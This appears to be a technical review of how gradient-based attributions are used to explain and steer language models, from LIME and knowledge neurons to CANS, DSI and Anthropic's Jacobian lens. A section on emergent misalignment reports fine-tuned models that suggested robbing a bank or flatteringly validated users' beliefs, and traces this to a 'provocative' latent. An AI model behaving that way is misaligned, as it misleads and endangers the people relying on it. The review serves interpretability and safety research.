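On POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, LIME raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 79.83% to 87.89%, compared with 87.00% for the best competing method. On the easiest version of a similar test about sounds, it raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 56.19% to 63.36%. The share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned at least one nonexistent object fell from 52.0% to 42.7%, but the captions also covered fewer of the real objects (72.0%, down from 75.2%).

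A rise in image relevance is not evidence that LIME works, since that is what it optimises. Allouche and Keshet provide better evidence by changing the target of the optimisation while keeping everything else the same:

| Change in relevance | Accuracy on POPE |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24% |
| More on random tokens | 83.35% |
| More on all image tokens (LIME) | 90.44% |
| Less on all image tokens | 82.65% |
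| More on the object in question | 92.12% |
| Less on the object in question | 79.82% |

Random changes made almost no difference, so the gain depends on which tokens receive more relevance. But Allouche and Keshet say that they used only questions about objects that were present. The right answer to these is always "yes", so a method that just made the model answer "yes" more often would also do well. LIME's gains on the full benchmark, which includes absent objects, count against that explanation. The description of this test may contain an error, because the reported F1 scores are lower than accuracy in all six rows. F1, which combines precision and recall, can't be lower than accuracy when every correct answer is "yes".

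The loss treats all image tokens alike, and its minimum would spread relevance evenly over the picture. In practice, the share of image relevance inside the correct object's outline rose from 0.27 to 0.35. Allouche and Keshet explain the uneven result with an approximation for small adjustments:

change in relevance ≈ (1/λ) × J F⁺ Jᵀ g

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, and g is the change in relevance that would reduce the loss fastest. J is the Jacobian of the relevance scores with respect to the keys and values, and F measures how much each adjustment alters the next-token probabilities (F⁺ is its pseudoinverse). Relevance therefore changes most where shifting it has little effect on the model's prediction. This explains why the increase is uneven, but only the experiment shows that the increase tends to fall on the right object.

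LIME made LLaVA 9.43 times slower with seven steps and 6.73 times slower with five. Another method, MemVR, changes internal representations without computing attributions and slowed the model by only 4%. On the easiest version of POPE, the model's accuracy was 88.5% with MemVR and 90.27% with LIME, and its captions covered more real objects with MemVR (80.8%). For most uses, LIME's extra accuracy is unlikely to justify the delay.

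### Learning an attention bias for each token

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues start with an intervention and derive scores from it. They put three contradictory passwords in a long prompt and asked Llama-2-7B for the password. The model favoured the first. They then added a bias to the attention scores of the second password's tokens. As they increased it, the second password's probability rose from about 14% to 40%, and the model's answer changed.

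Attention bias optimization (ABO) learns one such bias for every token in the prompt, shared by all heads and layers. A bias of α multiplies a token's attention weight by eᵅ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. With a bias of 1, for example, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.40. ABO searches for the biases that minimise

−log p(target token) + λ × Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as αᵢ grows. The second term keeps most biases low, and the learned biases serve as the attribution scores.

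Zhang and colleagues tested the scores by hiding a made-up password in irrelevant text. They measured the percentage of the total score that fell on the system prompt, the password sentence and the question. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Method | 1,000-token prompt | 4,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ABO | 41.75 | 18.83 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 |
| Gradient × input | 12.20 | 1.68 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 |
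| Equal scores | 7.50 | 1.88 |

(AT2 uses ablations to learn how much weight to give each attention head.)

The measure is harsh on long prompts, where the gradient methods look useless. In a 4,000-token prompt, about 75 tokens are relevant. If each of them scored 12 times as high as every irrelevant token, the ranking would be perfect, but the result would be only 18.7. ABO also has an advantage on this measure because its penalty suppresses the small scores that add up over a long text.

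A pruning test that depends only on the ranking gives better evidence. When Qwen3-14B answered questions using only the highest-scoring 5% of a long prompt, its accuracy was 51.2% with ABO, 36.2% with AT2 and 10.1% with the gradient norm. When half of the prompt was kept, their accuracies differed by about two points at most.

ABO needs 50 to 200 optimisation steps to explain one target token, and each step takes about as much computation as gradient × input. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores can vary from run to run.

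They used the scores to steer Mistral-7B by editing its prompts. Replacing the tokens most responsible for toxic words with spaces lowered the average toxicity of the output from 0.53 to 0.24, compared with 0.28 for AT2. Replacing the top-scoring token in neutral prompts with the word "positive" raised the share of positive outputs from 46.4% to 81.5%, compared with 68.3% for the best competing method. Neither test included randomly chosen tokens as a control, and inserting "positive" almost anywhere in a short prompt could make the output more positive.

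Zhang and colleagues also changed the attention biases directly to correct reasoning errors. One problem describes a dance class of 20 students in which 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz and the rest take hip-hop. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B applied the 25% to all 20 students and answered that 55% take hip-hop. With a positive bias on "remaining", it gave the correct answer, 60%. The same approach corrected the model's answers to 45 of 50 mathematics problems that it had misread.

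This is good evidence that attention biases can change a model's reasoning, but not that attribution scores can find the right tokens, because Zhang and colleagues chose the tokens by hand after seeing the errors. ABO couldn't simply have replaced this manual selection. It searches for biases that make a given target token more likely, and someone who needs the model to solve the problem doesn't yet know the answer to use as the target.

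## Can attributions pick out the neurons and features to change?

GrAInS adds a vector at every position in every layer, which likely changes far more of the model than is necessary to steer a single behaviour. A narrower intervention changes only the neurons or SAE latents responsible for the behaviour. Researchers use gradients to shortlist candidates, then suppress, amplify or rescale them.

### Knowledge neurons

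Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT. BERT can fill in blanks, so they turned each fact into prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They then used IG to score how much each of the 36,864 feed-forward neurons, at the position of the blank, contributed to the probability of the right answer. For each score, they moved the neuron from 0 to its actual activation in 20 steps.

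A neuron can score highly because of a prompt's wording or grammar rather than the fact itself. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine wordings per fact. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored above 20% of the maximum, then kept only those selected for most wordings. This left about four neurons per fact.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons by activity alone, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling them also lowered it, by 1.3%. This method seems to pick out neurons that are active on almost any prompt. Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared 1.92 neurons on average when neurons were chosen by activity, compared with 0.09 under IG.

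Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from each selected neuron's output weights and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. The gradients were therefore useful for choosing which neurons to edit, although the embeddings determined what the edit was.

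Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, dispute the idea that such neurons store knowledge. They ran the same search on grammar and found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely, which fits the idea that it represents grammatical number. But it made "scattered" less likely too, even though that word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" appears more often with plurals, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

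The edits were also weak. Zeroing the number neurons changed BERT's choice of word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. This is compatible with the 29% average drop in probability, because a right answer whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.43 can still be the most likely one.

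Niu and colleagues found a different problem with ROME, an editing method that doesn't use gradients to choose where to edit. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Ottawa" with "is the capital of Canada". A person who had come to believe that Rome was the capital would not complete the second sentence that way.

IG found neurons that influence an answer, but changing a handful of them usually didn't control the answer. This is a problem under any definition of "knowledge", even though whether these neurons contain knowledge depends partly on the definition.

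### Removing latents that don't belong

A list of neurons is also hard to check, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) scored SAE latents instead. They estimated the effect of changing each latent with attribution patching or by averaging the gradient at ten points. Attribution patching was accurate except in the earliest parts of the model, where it underestimated the effects, so they used the averaged gradient.

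They used the scores in a procedure called SHIFT, which removes a classifier's reliance on information it shouldn't use:

1. Score the latents by how much they contribute to the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person read texts that activate each high-scoring latent and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier a little more on the same data.

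Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The scores produced a shortlist of 67 latents, of which Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

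| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Ideally, agreement with gender would be 50%, which is chance. SHIFT came close to this without any biographies of male nurses or female professors. The neuron version did much worse, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove. They couldn't run SHIFT on neurons because almost none were interpretable.

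The scores identified what the classifier was using, but that included both gender and profession. A person who understood the task had to separate the two. This was easy for gender and nursing, but would be harder if the unwanted signal were something nobody recognised. The comparisons also don't include removing 55 of the 67 latents at random, which would show how much the person's judgment contributed.

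### Latents behind misaligned answers

Fine-tuning a language model on wrong answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which was fine-tuned to give incorrect car maintenance advice and then suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. To find the cause, OpenAI's researchers compared activations before and after fine-tuning and picked out latents that had become more active. One of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them.

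However, a latent can become much more active without causing the behaviour, and the comparison requires two closely related models. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) avoids both problems by using gradients in a single model.

Let a be the activation vector at one token of the prompt, in a middle layer, and ā its average over many prompts. Let d be a latent's direction, a vector of length 1. The dot product a · d measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Ablating the latent means replacing a · d with its average value, ā · d, which changes the activation by

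−((a − ā) · d) d

Let L be the loss on a completion that shows the behaviour, meaning the negative of its log-probability, and let g be the gradient of L at a. The first-order approximation multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation:

change in L ≈ −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

This is the latent's attribution score, an estimate of how much the loss would rise if the latent were set to its average. A positive score means the latent made the completion more likely. Suppose g · d = −0.02 and (a − ā) · d = 3. Moving the activation one unit along d would lower the loss by 0.02, and the activation is 3 units above average in that direction. The score is −(−0.02) × 3 = 0.06, so setting the latent to its average should raise the loss by 0.06 and make the completion about 6% less likely.

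Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with two million latents. After one backward pass to get g, each score takes only two dot products. They average each latent's scores over the prompt's tokens.

A ranking by gradient alone would measure sensitivity instead of contribution, so a latent that did nothing to produce the completion could rank first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend plain gradients for finding latents that could steer a model towards a completion, and attribution for finding those that led to it. For the same reason, they prefer completions that the model itself produced.

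### Paired completions

Many latents raise the probability of almost any sensible answer, for example by identifying the language or the topic. To cancel them out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a contrastive target. They sample two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtract one score from the other.

The prompt comes before the completion, so its activations are the same for both completions and only the gradient differs. If a latent is 3 units above average, and g · d is −0.02 for the misaligned completion and −0.018 for the aligned one, the scores are 0.06 and 0.054, a difference of only 0.006. If g · d is instead +0.01 for the aligned completion, its score is −0.03 and the difference is 0.09. In this second case, the latent made the misaligned completion more likely and the aligned one less likely, so it is a much better candidate for causing the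 behaviour.

Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of any one prompt. The method only works on prompts where the model sometimes misbehaves and sometimes doesn't, and a person or another model has to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

### Two models with known faults

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution, using 35 pairs of completions for the first model and 148 for the second.

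They then tested every selected latent by steering. They subtracted its direction from the faulty model's activations to see if the bad behaviour became rarer, and added it to a separate, well-behaved model to see if the behaviour appeared. For the health model, GPT-5 graded the results. They ran the same tests on the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the faulty and well-behaved models.

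In both case studies, the latents chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by activation differences, and more of them could steer the model, in either direction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't find this surprising, since only the attribution scores use examples of the behaviour. The result is still useful because attribution did better while using only one model.

The comparison leaves out ranking by plain gradient, the most relevant alternative. Adding a latent to a well-behaved model can cause bad behaviour even if the latent is inactive in the faulty model, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing themselves say plain gradients are better suited to finding such latents. Subtracting latents from the faulty model is a fairer test of attribution than adding them to a well-behaved one.

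The same latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the "provocative" feature, had the largest difference in attribution in both case studies. Steering a well-behaved model with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40% (presumably percentage points), more than any other latent on either list. The words most closely associated with its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activate it most are emotional political arguments.

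The latent's top rank on both lists supports the idea that one feature causes both faults. The 53% and 40% figures are weaker evidence, because strong steering with this latent produces aggressive text that often uses violent rhetoric, and a grader would probably call such text misaligned whatever had caused the original fault. Steering can also damage the text in general. OpenAI reported that answers in the earlier experiments were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly when steering was strong enough to cause misalignment.

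Dupre la Tour and Mossing also ignore the SAE's encoder, which decides which latents are active, and use a · d as the latent's strength. But two million directions can't all be at right angles in a space with only thousands of dimensions, so a latent can get a score while it is inactive. If latent A has a strength of 5, latent B is inactive, and their directions have a dot product of 0.6, then a · d for latent B is 3, the same as in the example above. Steering might not reveal the mistake, because adding B's direction also moves the activation partway along A's.

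The researchers already knew about the faults in both models and had prompts that triggered them. The case studies therefore show that attribution can help explain a known problem. To find an unknown one, researchers would first have to notice some bad answers.

### Changing every neuron by the right amount

A shortlist either includes a part or leaves it out, without accounting for what else that part does. *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to calculate a separate multiplier for every feed-forward neuron, so that neurons with other important functions change less.

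A multiplier of 1 leaves a neuron unchanged. The target is the average log-probability of selected words in the model's own responses. Wu and colleagues raise the probability of phrases such as "not ethical" in a model's refusals to make it safer, and lower the probability of toxic phrases to make it less toxic. If a neuron's activation is h, raising its multiplier by 0.1 adds 0.1h to the activation, so the derivative of the target with respect to the multiplier is h times the gradient with respect to the activation. Summing this product over token positions and averaging over examples gives each neuron a gradient × activation score, g. The neuron should be strengthened if g is positive and weakened if it is negative.

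The second ingredient is a penalty for disturbing the model's general abilities. Wu and colleagues have the unmodified model continue passages from Wikipedia, then use the KL divergence to measure how far the intervention would shift the probabilities of those continuations. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum for the unmodified model. The gradient is zero there, so the approximation has to use second derivatives. For neuron j, the relevant number is Fⱼ, the average squared derivative of a continuation's log-probability with respect to the neuron's multiplier.

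If Δⱼ is the change in neuron j's multiplier, the problem is to

maximise Σⱼ gⱼΔⱼ, while keeping ½ Σⱼ (Fⱼ + λ)Δⱼ² ≤ ε

where ε is the budget for disturbance and λ is a small constant that prevents huge changes to neurons with an F near zero. At the best solution, a little more change to any neuron must give the same benefit for the same cost. The extra benefit is gⱼ and the extra cost is (Fⱼ + λ)Δⱼ, so the change has to be proportional to the ratio of g to F + λ:

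Δⱼ = c × gⱼ / (Fⱼ + λ), where c = √(2ε / Σₖ (gₖ² / (Fₖ + λ)))

Suppose neuron A has g = 0.4 and F + λ = 4, while neuron B has g = 0.2 and F + λ = 1. With a budget of 0.04, c is 1, so A's multiplier rises by 0.1 and B's by 0.2. The predicted gain in the target is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08. A's multiplier changes half as much as B's, even though A's attribution score is twice as high. If we ranked neurons by attribution and used the whole budget on A, the predicted gain would be only 0.057.

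Wu and colleagues limit the multipliers to between 0.25 and 1.75 for safety and toxicity, but not for hallucination. They then build the multipliers into the model's weights, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

They compared CANS with supervised fine-tuning, CAA and several neuron methods. One of these, which they call gradient-only, scales the neurons with the highest scores by a single shared amount. "Ability" in the table is the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and all figures are percentages:

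| Method | Successful attacks, Llama-3-8B | Ability | Toxic prompts, Qwen3-4B | Ability | Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 14.00 | 68.87 | 19.17 | 74.48 | 17.75 | 73.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.75 | 65.07 | 4.50 | 73.91 | 12.00 | 71.53 |
| CAA | 14.75 | 60.23 | 19.50 | 75.04 | 14.75 | 70.57 |
| Gradient-only | 1.25 | 60.31 | 4.33 | 72.77 | 3.25 | 68.77 |
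| CANS | 1.00 | 65.31 | 1.00 | 74.96 | 0.75 | 73.01 |

The gradient-only results show that attribution scores can find neurons that change a behaviour. On Llama-3-8B, the gradient-only method stopped nearly as many attacks as CANS but reduced ability by 8.56 points, compared with 3.56 for CANS. The cost term may not explain all of this difference, because CANS also gives each neuron its own multiplier. Testing CANS with the same F for every neuron would show how much the cost term contributes.

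CANS lowered Qwen3-4B's hallucination rate only from 32.50% to 29.75%, and fine-tuning did slightly better. Wu and colleagues suggest that a few target words give too little guidance for reducing hallucination, which depends on what the model knows.

Some of the large drop in hallucination for Llama-3.1-8B could come from the model declining to answer more often. The procedure rewards answers that a judge model labelled truthful, and one of the examples is "I don't know". We can't tell from the hallucination rate how much of the drop this explains. None of the three ability tests is designed to detect whether a model refuses harmless questions because they sound dangerous. The table also reports each steering method's best result among the settings tried, so results at a strength chosen beforehand could be weaker.

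### Revising the shortlist

The formula behind CANS treats each neuron separately. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents DSI, a method that also starts from gradients but then accounts for how the selected neurons affect one another. DSI changes a small number of neurons, which here are single entries in the outputs of attention heads.

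Ernst and colleagues used 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list of words. They ran the model on prompts with ten solved examples and on prompts with none, and averaged the difference in each neuron's activation between the two. Multiplying this average difference by the gradient estimates how much adding it to the neuron's activation would help the model when the prompt has no examples. This resembles attribution patching, and the gradient comes from a backward pass with LRP rules, as in RelP.

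The neurons with the highest estimates are only a starting point. An optimiser then takes up to 50 steps, each time recalculating the effects with the current changes in place. It can replace neurons and adjust the strength of each one, but it can't exceed the chosen number of neurons. The table gives the average accuracy on prompts with no examples when the methods changed 64 neurons. In "new answer" tasks, the answer doesn't appear in the prompt:

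| Method | Llama 3.2, new answer | Llama 3.2, answer in prompt | Qwen 3, new answer | Qwen 3, answer in prompt | Gemma 3, new answer | Gemma 3, answer in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2% | 28% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 12% |
| Plain gradient | 65% | 56% | 59% | 51% | 74% | 78% |
| LRP gradient | 66% | 73% | 53% | 65% | 72% | 74% |
| LRP gradient, then optimiser (DSI) | 89% | 98% | 87% | 98% | 86% | 96% |

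Changing 64 neurons chosen from one set of gradients was enough to make each model perform most of these tasks fairly well. This effect is much stronger than the one Dai and colleagues got by zeroing or doubling knowledge neurons, but the tasks are different, and the changes here add activation patterns from prompts where the model succeeds.

The optimiser added 14 to 34 percentage points. Ernst and colleagues conclude that the LRP gradient also helps consistently, but with 64 neurons and no optimiser, that gradient beat the plain gradient in three columns and did worse in the other three.

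The optimiser improves results, possibly because the gradients chose some of the wrong neurons, or because the neurons were good but had the wrong strengths. Without the optimiser, all 64 neurons share one strength. Evidence supports both explanations. On English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2, some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimates made the right answer less likely when Ernst and colleagues changed them one at a time. The best strength also varied a lot between neurons and depended on which other neurons had changed.

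Wu and colleagues had more success with first-order estimates. When they halved 8,000 neurons at a time, nearly all of their predictions for the target were within 20% of the measured change. Errors for individual neurons can cancel in a group that large, but they are less likely to cancel in a set of 64. Testing or revising the shortlist is therefore more important for methods that change only a few neurons.

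Small sets may also be less interpretable than they look. Ernst and colleagues used DSI to make Gemma-2 9B include particular concepts in its writing, with 256 neurons per concept. Concepts with similar sets tended to have related meanings, which suggests that the sets reflect something about the concepts. But across 150 very different concepts, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. At least a quarter of a typical set therefore seems to help with steering in general, and would be misleading as an explanation of how the model represents a particular concept.

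## Can gradients supply the direction of the change?

A gradient can supply the direction of the change, since a small step along it raises the target fastest. GrAInS instead uses gradients to choose which tokens to mask, and the vector it adds to the model is a difference between activations. DSI also uses gradients to choose neurons, but takes the change from prompts with solved examples.

Steering usually takes a larger change, and a single gradient may not be accurate over that distance. One solution is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Another is to average the gradient over many prompts and use the average as a fixed direction.

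### Early methods

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) steered GPT-2 with small gradient steps. A small classifier or a list of words scored how well the text matched an attribute such as positive sentiment. Before GPT-2 chose each token, the method moved the model's stored attention keys and values slightly along the gradient of that score. Following the classifier alone can produce text that scores well but reads badly, so the method also penalised departures from GPT-2's original predictions. LIME has the same structure but uses a different score to shift relevance towards image tokens.

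Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, added a vector to GPT-2's activations and used the gradient of a chosen sentence's log-probability to adjust the vector until the model wrote that sentence. This worked almost perfectly for English sentences from several domains. A vector that reproduces one sentence may not capture a general behaviour, but Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) found that vectors optimised on a single example could change safety-related behaviour on other prompts too.

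### Optimising sparse queries

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, change the queries of attention heads because this alters what the model retrieves from the text without directly overwriting the residual stream. In their main test, a model receives a map of a grid with walls and must give a path from start to goal. The target is a short path, a long path, or a safe path with few cells next to walls.

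The method has six steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder for each query head in one middle layer.
2. For each kind of path, average the latents over labelled examples. This average is the prototype for that kind.
3. Let the model write an ordinary answer, and encode its queries as a vector of latents, z.
4. Score how close z is to the target prototype compared with the others.
5. Move z along the gradient of the logarithm of that score, and repeat until the gradient is close to zero.
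6. Decode z into queries, put them back into the layer, and let the model continue from there.

If dₖ is the squared distance from z to prototype cₖ, the score for target T is

P(T) = exp(−d_T) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ)

and the gradient of its logarithm works out to

2 × (c_T − Σₖ P(k) cₖ)

which is twice the difference between the target prototype and the average of all the prototypes, weighted by their current scores. Suppose the prototypes for short, safe and long paths are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and z starts at (0, 0). Each score is 0.33. With the target "safe" and a step size of 0.5, the first step moves z to (0, 0.67) and raises the score to 0.65. The third step takes z to (0, 1.22), past the prototype, because the score also rewards distance from the other two.

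The language model doesn't appear in this gradient. The steps make the queries more like those in past examples of safe paths, but only an experiment can show whether the model then writes a safe path. With two prototypes, the gradient would always point along the line between them, so optimisation would follow the same direction as a static steering vector and adapt only the distance. With three or more, the direction can also change between steps.

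These are the percentages of successful paths with Qwen3-4B, where a path must be valid and also meet the target:

| Method | Short | Safe | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 29.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| CAA | 53.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Static vector, sparse queries | 54.8 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| Gradient steps, ordinary queries | 54.0 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Gradient steps, sparse queries | 55.5 | 15.2 | 8.4 |

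On safe paths, a static vector in the sparse queries did 10 points better than CAA, which acts on the residual stream. Replacing the static vector with gradient steps added only one point, so most of the gain seems to come from changing the queries. Even the best method failed on about 85% of safe paths.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also argue that changing queries keeps the path valid. This held for Qwen, where about 21% of paths broke the rules, but not for Phi-3-mini, where 52–54% did, compared with 36–39% under CAA.

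A separate test on TruthfulQA better isolates the effect of the gradient steps, though it used ordinary queries instead of sparse ones. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Qwen scored 0.675 without steering, 0.708 with a static vector added to the queries, and 0.741 with gradient steps. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.737, 0.787 and 0.793. Gradient steps also changed the next-token probabilities much less than the static vector did. If the method used one prototype for true answers and one for false, both versions would have moved the queries in a fixed direction, and the advantage of gradient steps would come from choosing a better distance for each answer.

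The optimisation took between 107 and 422 steps on average, depending on the model and target. Each step should take little computation because it involves only latents and prototypes. The method has to generate a first answer before it can steer, and it needs trained autoencoders and labelled examples. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also fine-tuned each model on the task. They don't report running times.

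### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that computes an average gradient once and reuses it on any prompt (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a residual-stream direction that researchers can use both to read activations and to change them.

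Let h be the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t. Changing h slightly also changes the final-layer vectors at position t and at every later position t′. The Jacobian

∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

is the matrix that converts a small change in h into the resulting change at t′, to first order. The J-lens averages this matrix over all starting positions, all positions from there onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

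J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, the lens skips the remaining layers and uses this matrix in their place:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is its unembedding matrix. This gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that a person can read. Once J_ℓ exists, reading an activation takes no backward pass.

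Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. If v is the row for "spider", then v · h is the score for "spider" before normalisation. If we ignore the final normalisation, v is also the average gradient of the "spider" logit with respect to activations in layer ℓ. The readout is therefore a form of gradient × activation that uses an average gradient instead of the gradient for the current prompt.

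An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to h, which is equivalent to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses agree closely in the last few layers. In earlier layers, the J-lens produces readable words more reliably.

### Why average over prompts?

The gradient on a single prompt mixes an activation's general effect on what the model is likely to say with its effect specific to that prompt. For example, in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", information about spiders in a middle layer raises the logit of "8" because the prompt is about legs. In another prompt, the same information might raise the logit of "silk" or "Arachnida".

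Suppose ten prompts each ask a different question about spiders. On each prompt, a small push in a given direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 and the logit of the right answer by 2. Averaged over all ten, the effect on "spider" is still 0.5, but the effect on each answer is only 0.2, because each is raised on only one prompt. The average favours the word that the direction promotes across contexts, so "spider" can rank first in the readout even when the model is about to write "8".

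Attribution patching uses the gradient from the prompt itself, so it can estimate how much a part of the model contributed to the answer "8". The J-lens uses a fixed set of directions instead, which makes it less accurate on any single prompt. Its readout can show that "spider" is present in an activation, but finding out whether the model used "spider" to answer requires changing the activation.

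### Exchanging two coordinates

The simplest edits add a multiple of a J-lens vector to the activation or remove the activation's component along that vector. Gurnee and colleagues mostly swap one concept for another instead, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the vectors for the original token and its replacement. The activation's coordinates along them are

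c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which accounts for any overlap between the two vectors. If σ(c) is the same pair of numbers in the opposite order, the edited activation is

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and h is (3, 0, 2). The coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0 for "ant". A plain dot product would give 1.8 for "ant", but only because the two vectors overlap. After the swap, the coordinates are 0 for "spider" and 3 for "ant", so the new activation is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (1.8, 2.4, 2). The third entry is unchanged because both vectors are zero there.

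A J-lens vector is the direction that raises a word's logit fastest on average, for small changes. Using it for a swap isn't mathematically guaranteed to work, because a swap is not a small change and the model could represent the concept itself in some other direction.

### Changing an unspoken step

In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category and then name it. Asked for a sport, it chose soccer. Swapping the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" vector at every token position made it answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, a swap moved the replacement from outside the model's ten most likely answers into the top five in 88% of trials. This is a weak test of whether the lens finds the model's concepts, because the vectors are constructed to make the model more likely to say those words.

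Questions with an unstated middle step are a better test. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer from "8" to "6", although neither vector represents "6". Gurnee and colleagues tried 50 such questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the most likely one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

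The swap could still have worked for the wrong reason if the "spider" vector partly overlapped with the vector for "8". To check, they swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. The swap of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model then computed the new answer from the new animal.

They also tested whether the J-lens directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. For each concept, they built a vector without the lens by averaging activations from prompts about it and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split this vector into a sum of a few J-lens vectors and a remainder. In the last row of the table, they also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into them:

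| What the swap exchanged | Naming an item: replacement in top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance in the first test and 10–15% in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. Some advantage was likely, since the lens selects directions that affect the output. The last row is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that even the remainder worked largely by changing the J-lens coordinates in later layers.

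### Which answers follow the swap?

If many parts of the model read the same direction, one swap should change the answers to many different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

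This example worked better than most. In the full experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling its strength raised this to 101 trials, or 53%. Swaps worked best for countries, whose vectors were strongly present beforehand, and poorly for number words, whose vectors were only weakly present. The model may represent small numbers in directions that don't match the vectors for number tokens, or it may calculate with them in a way the lens misses.

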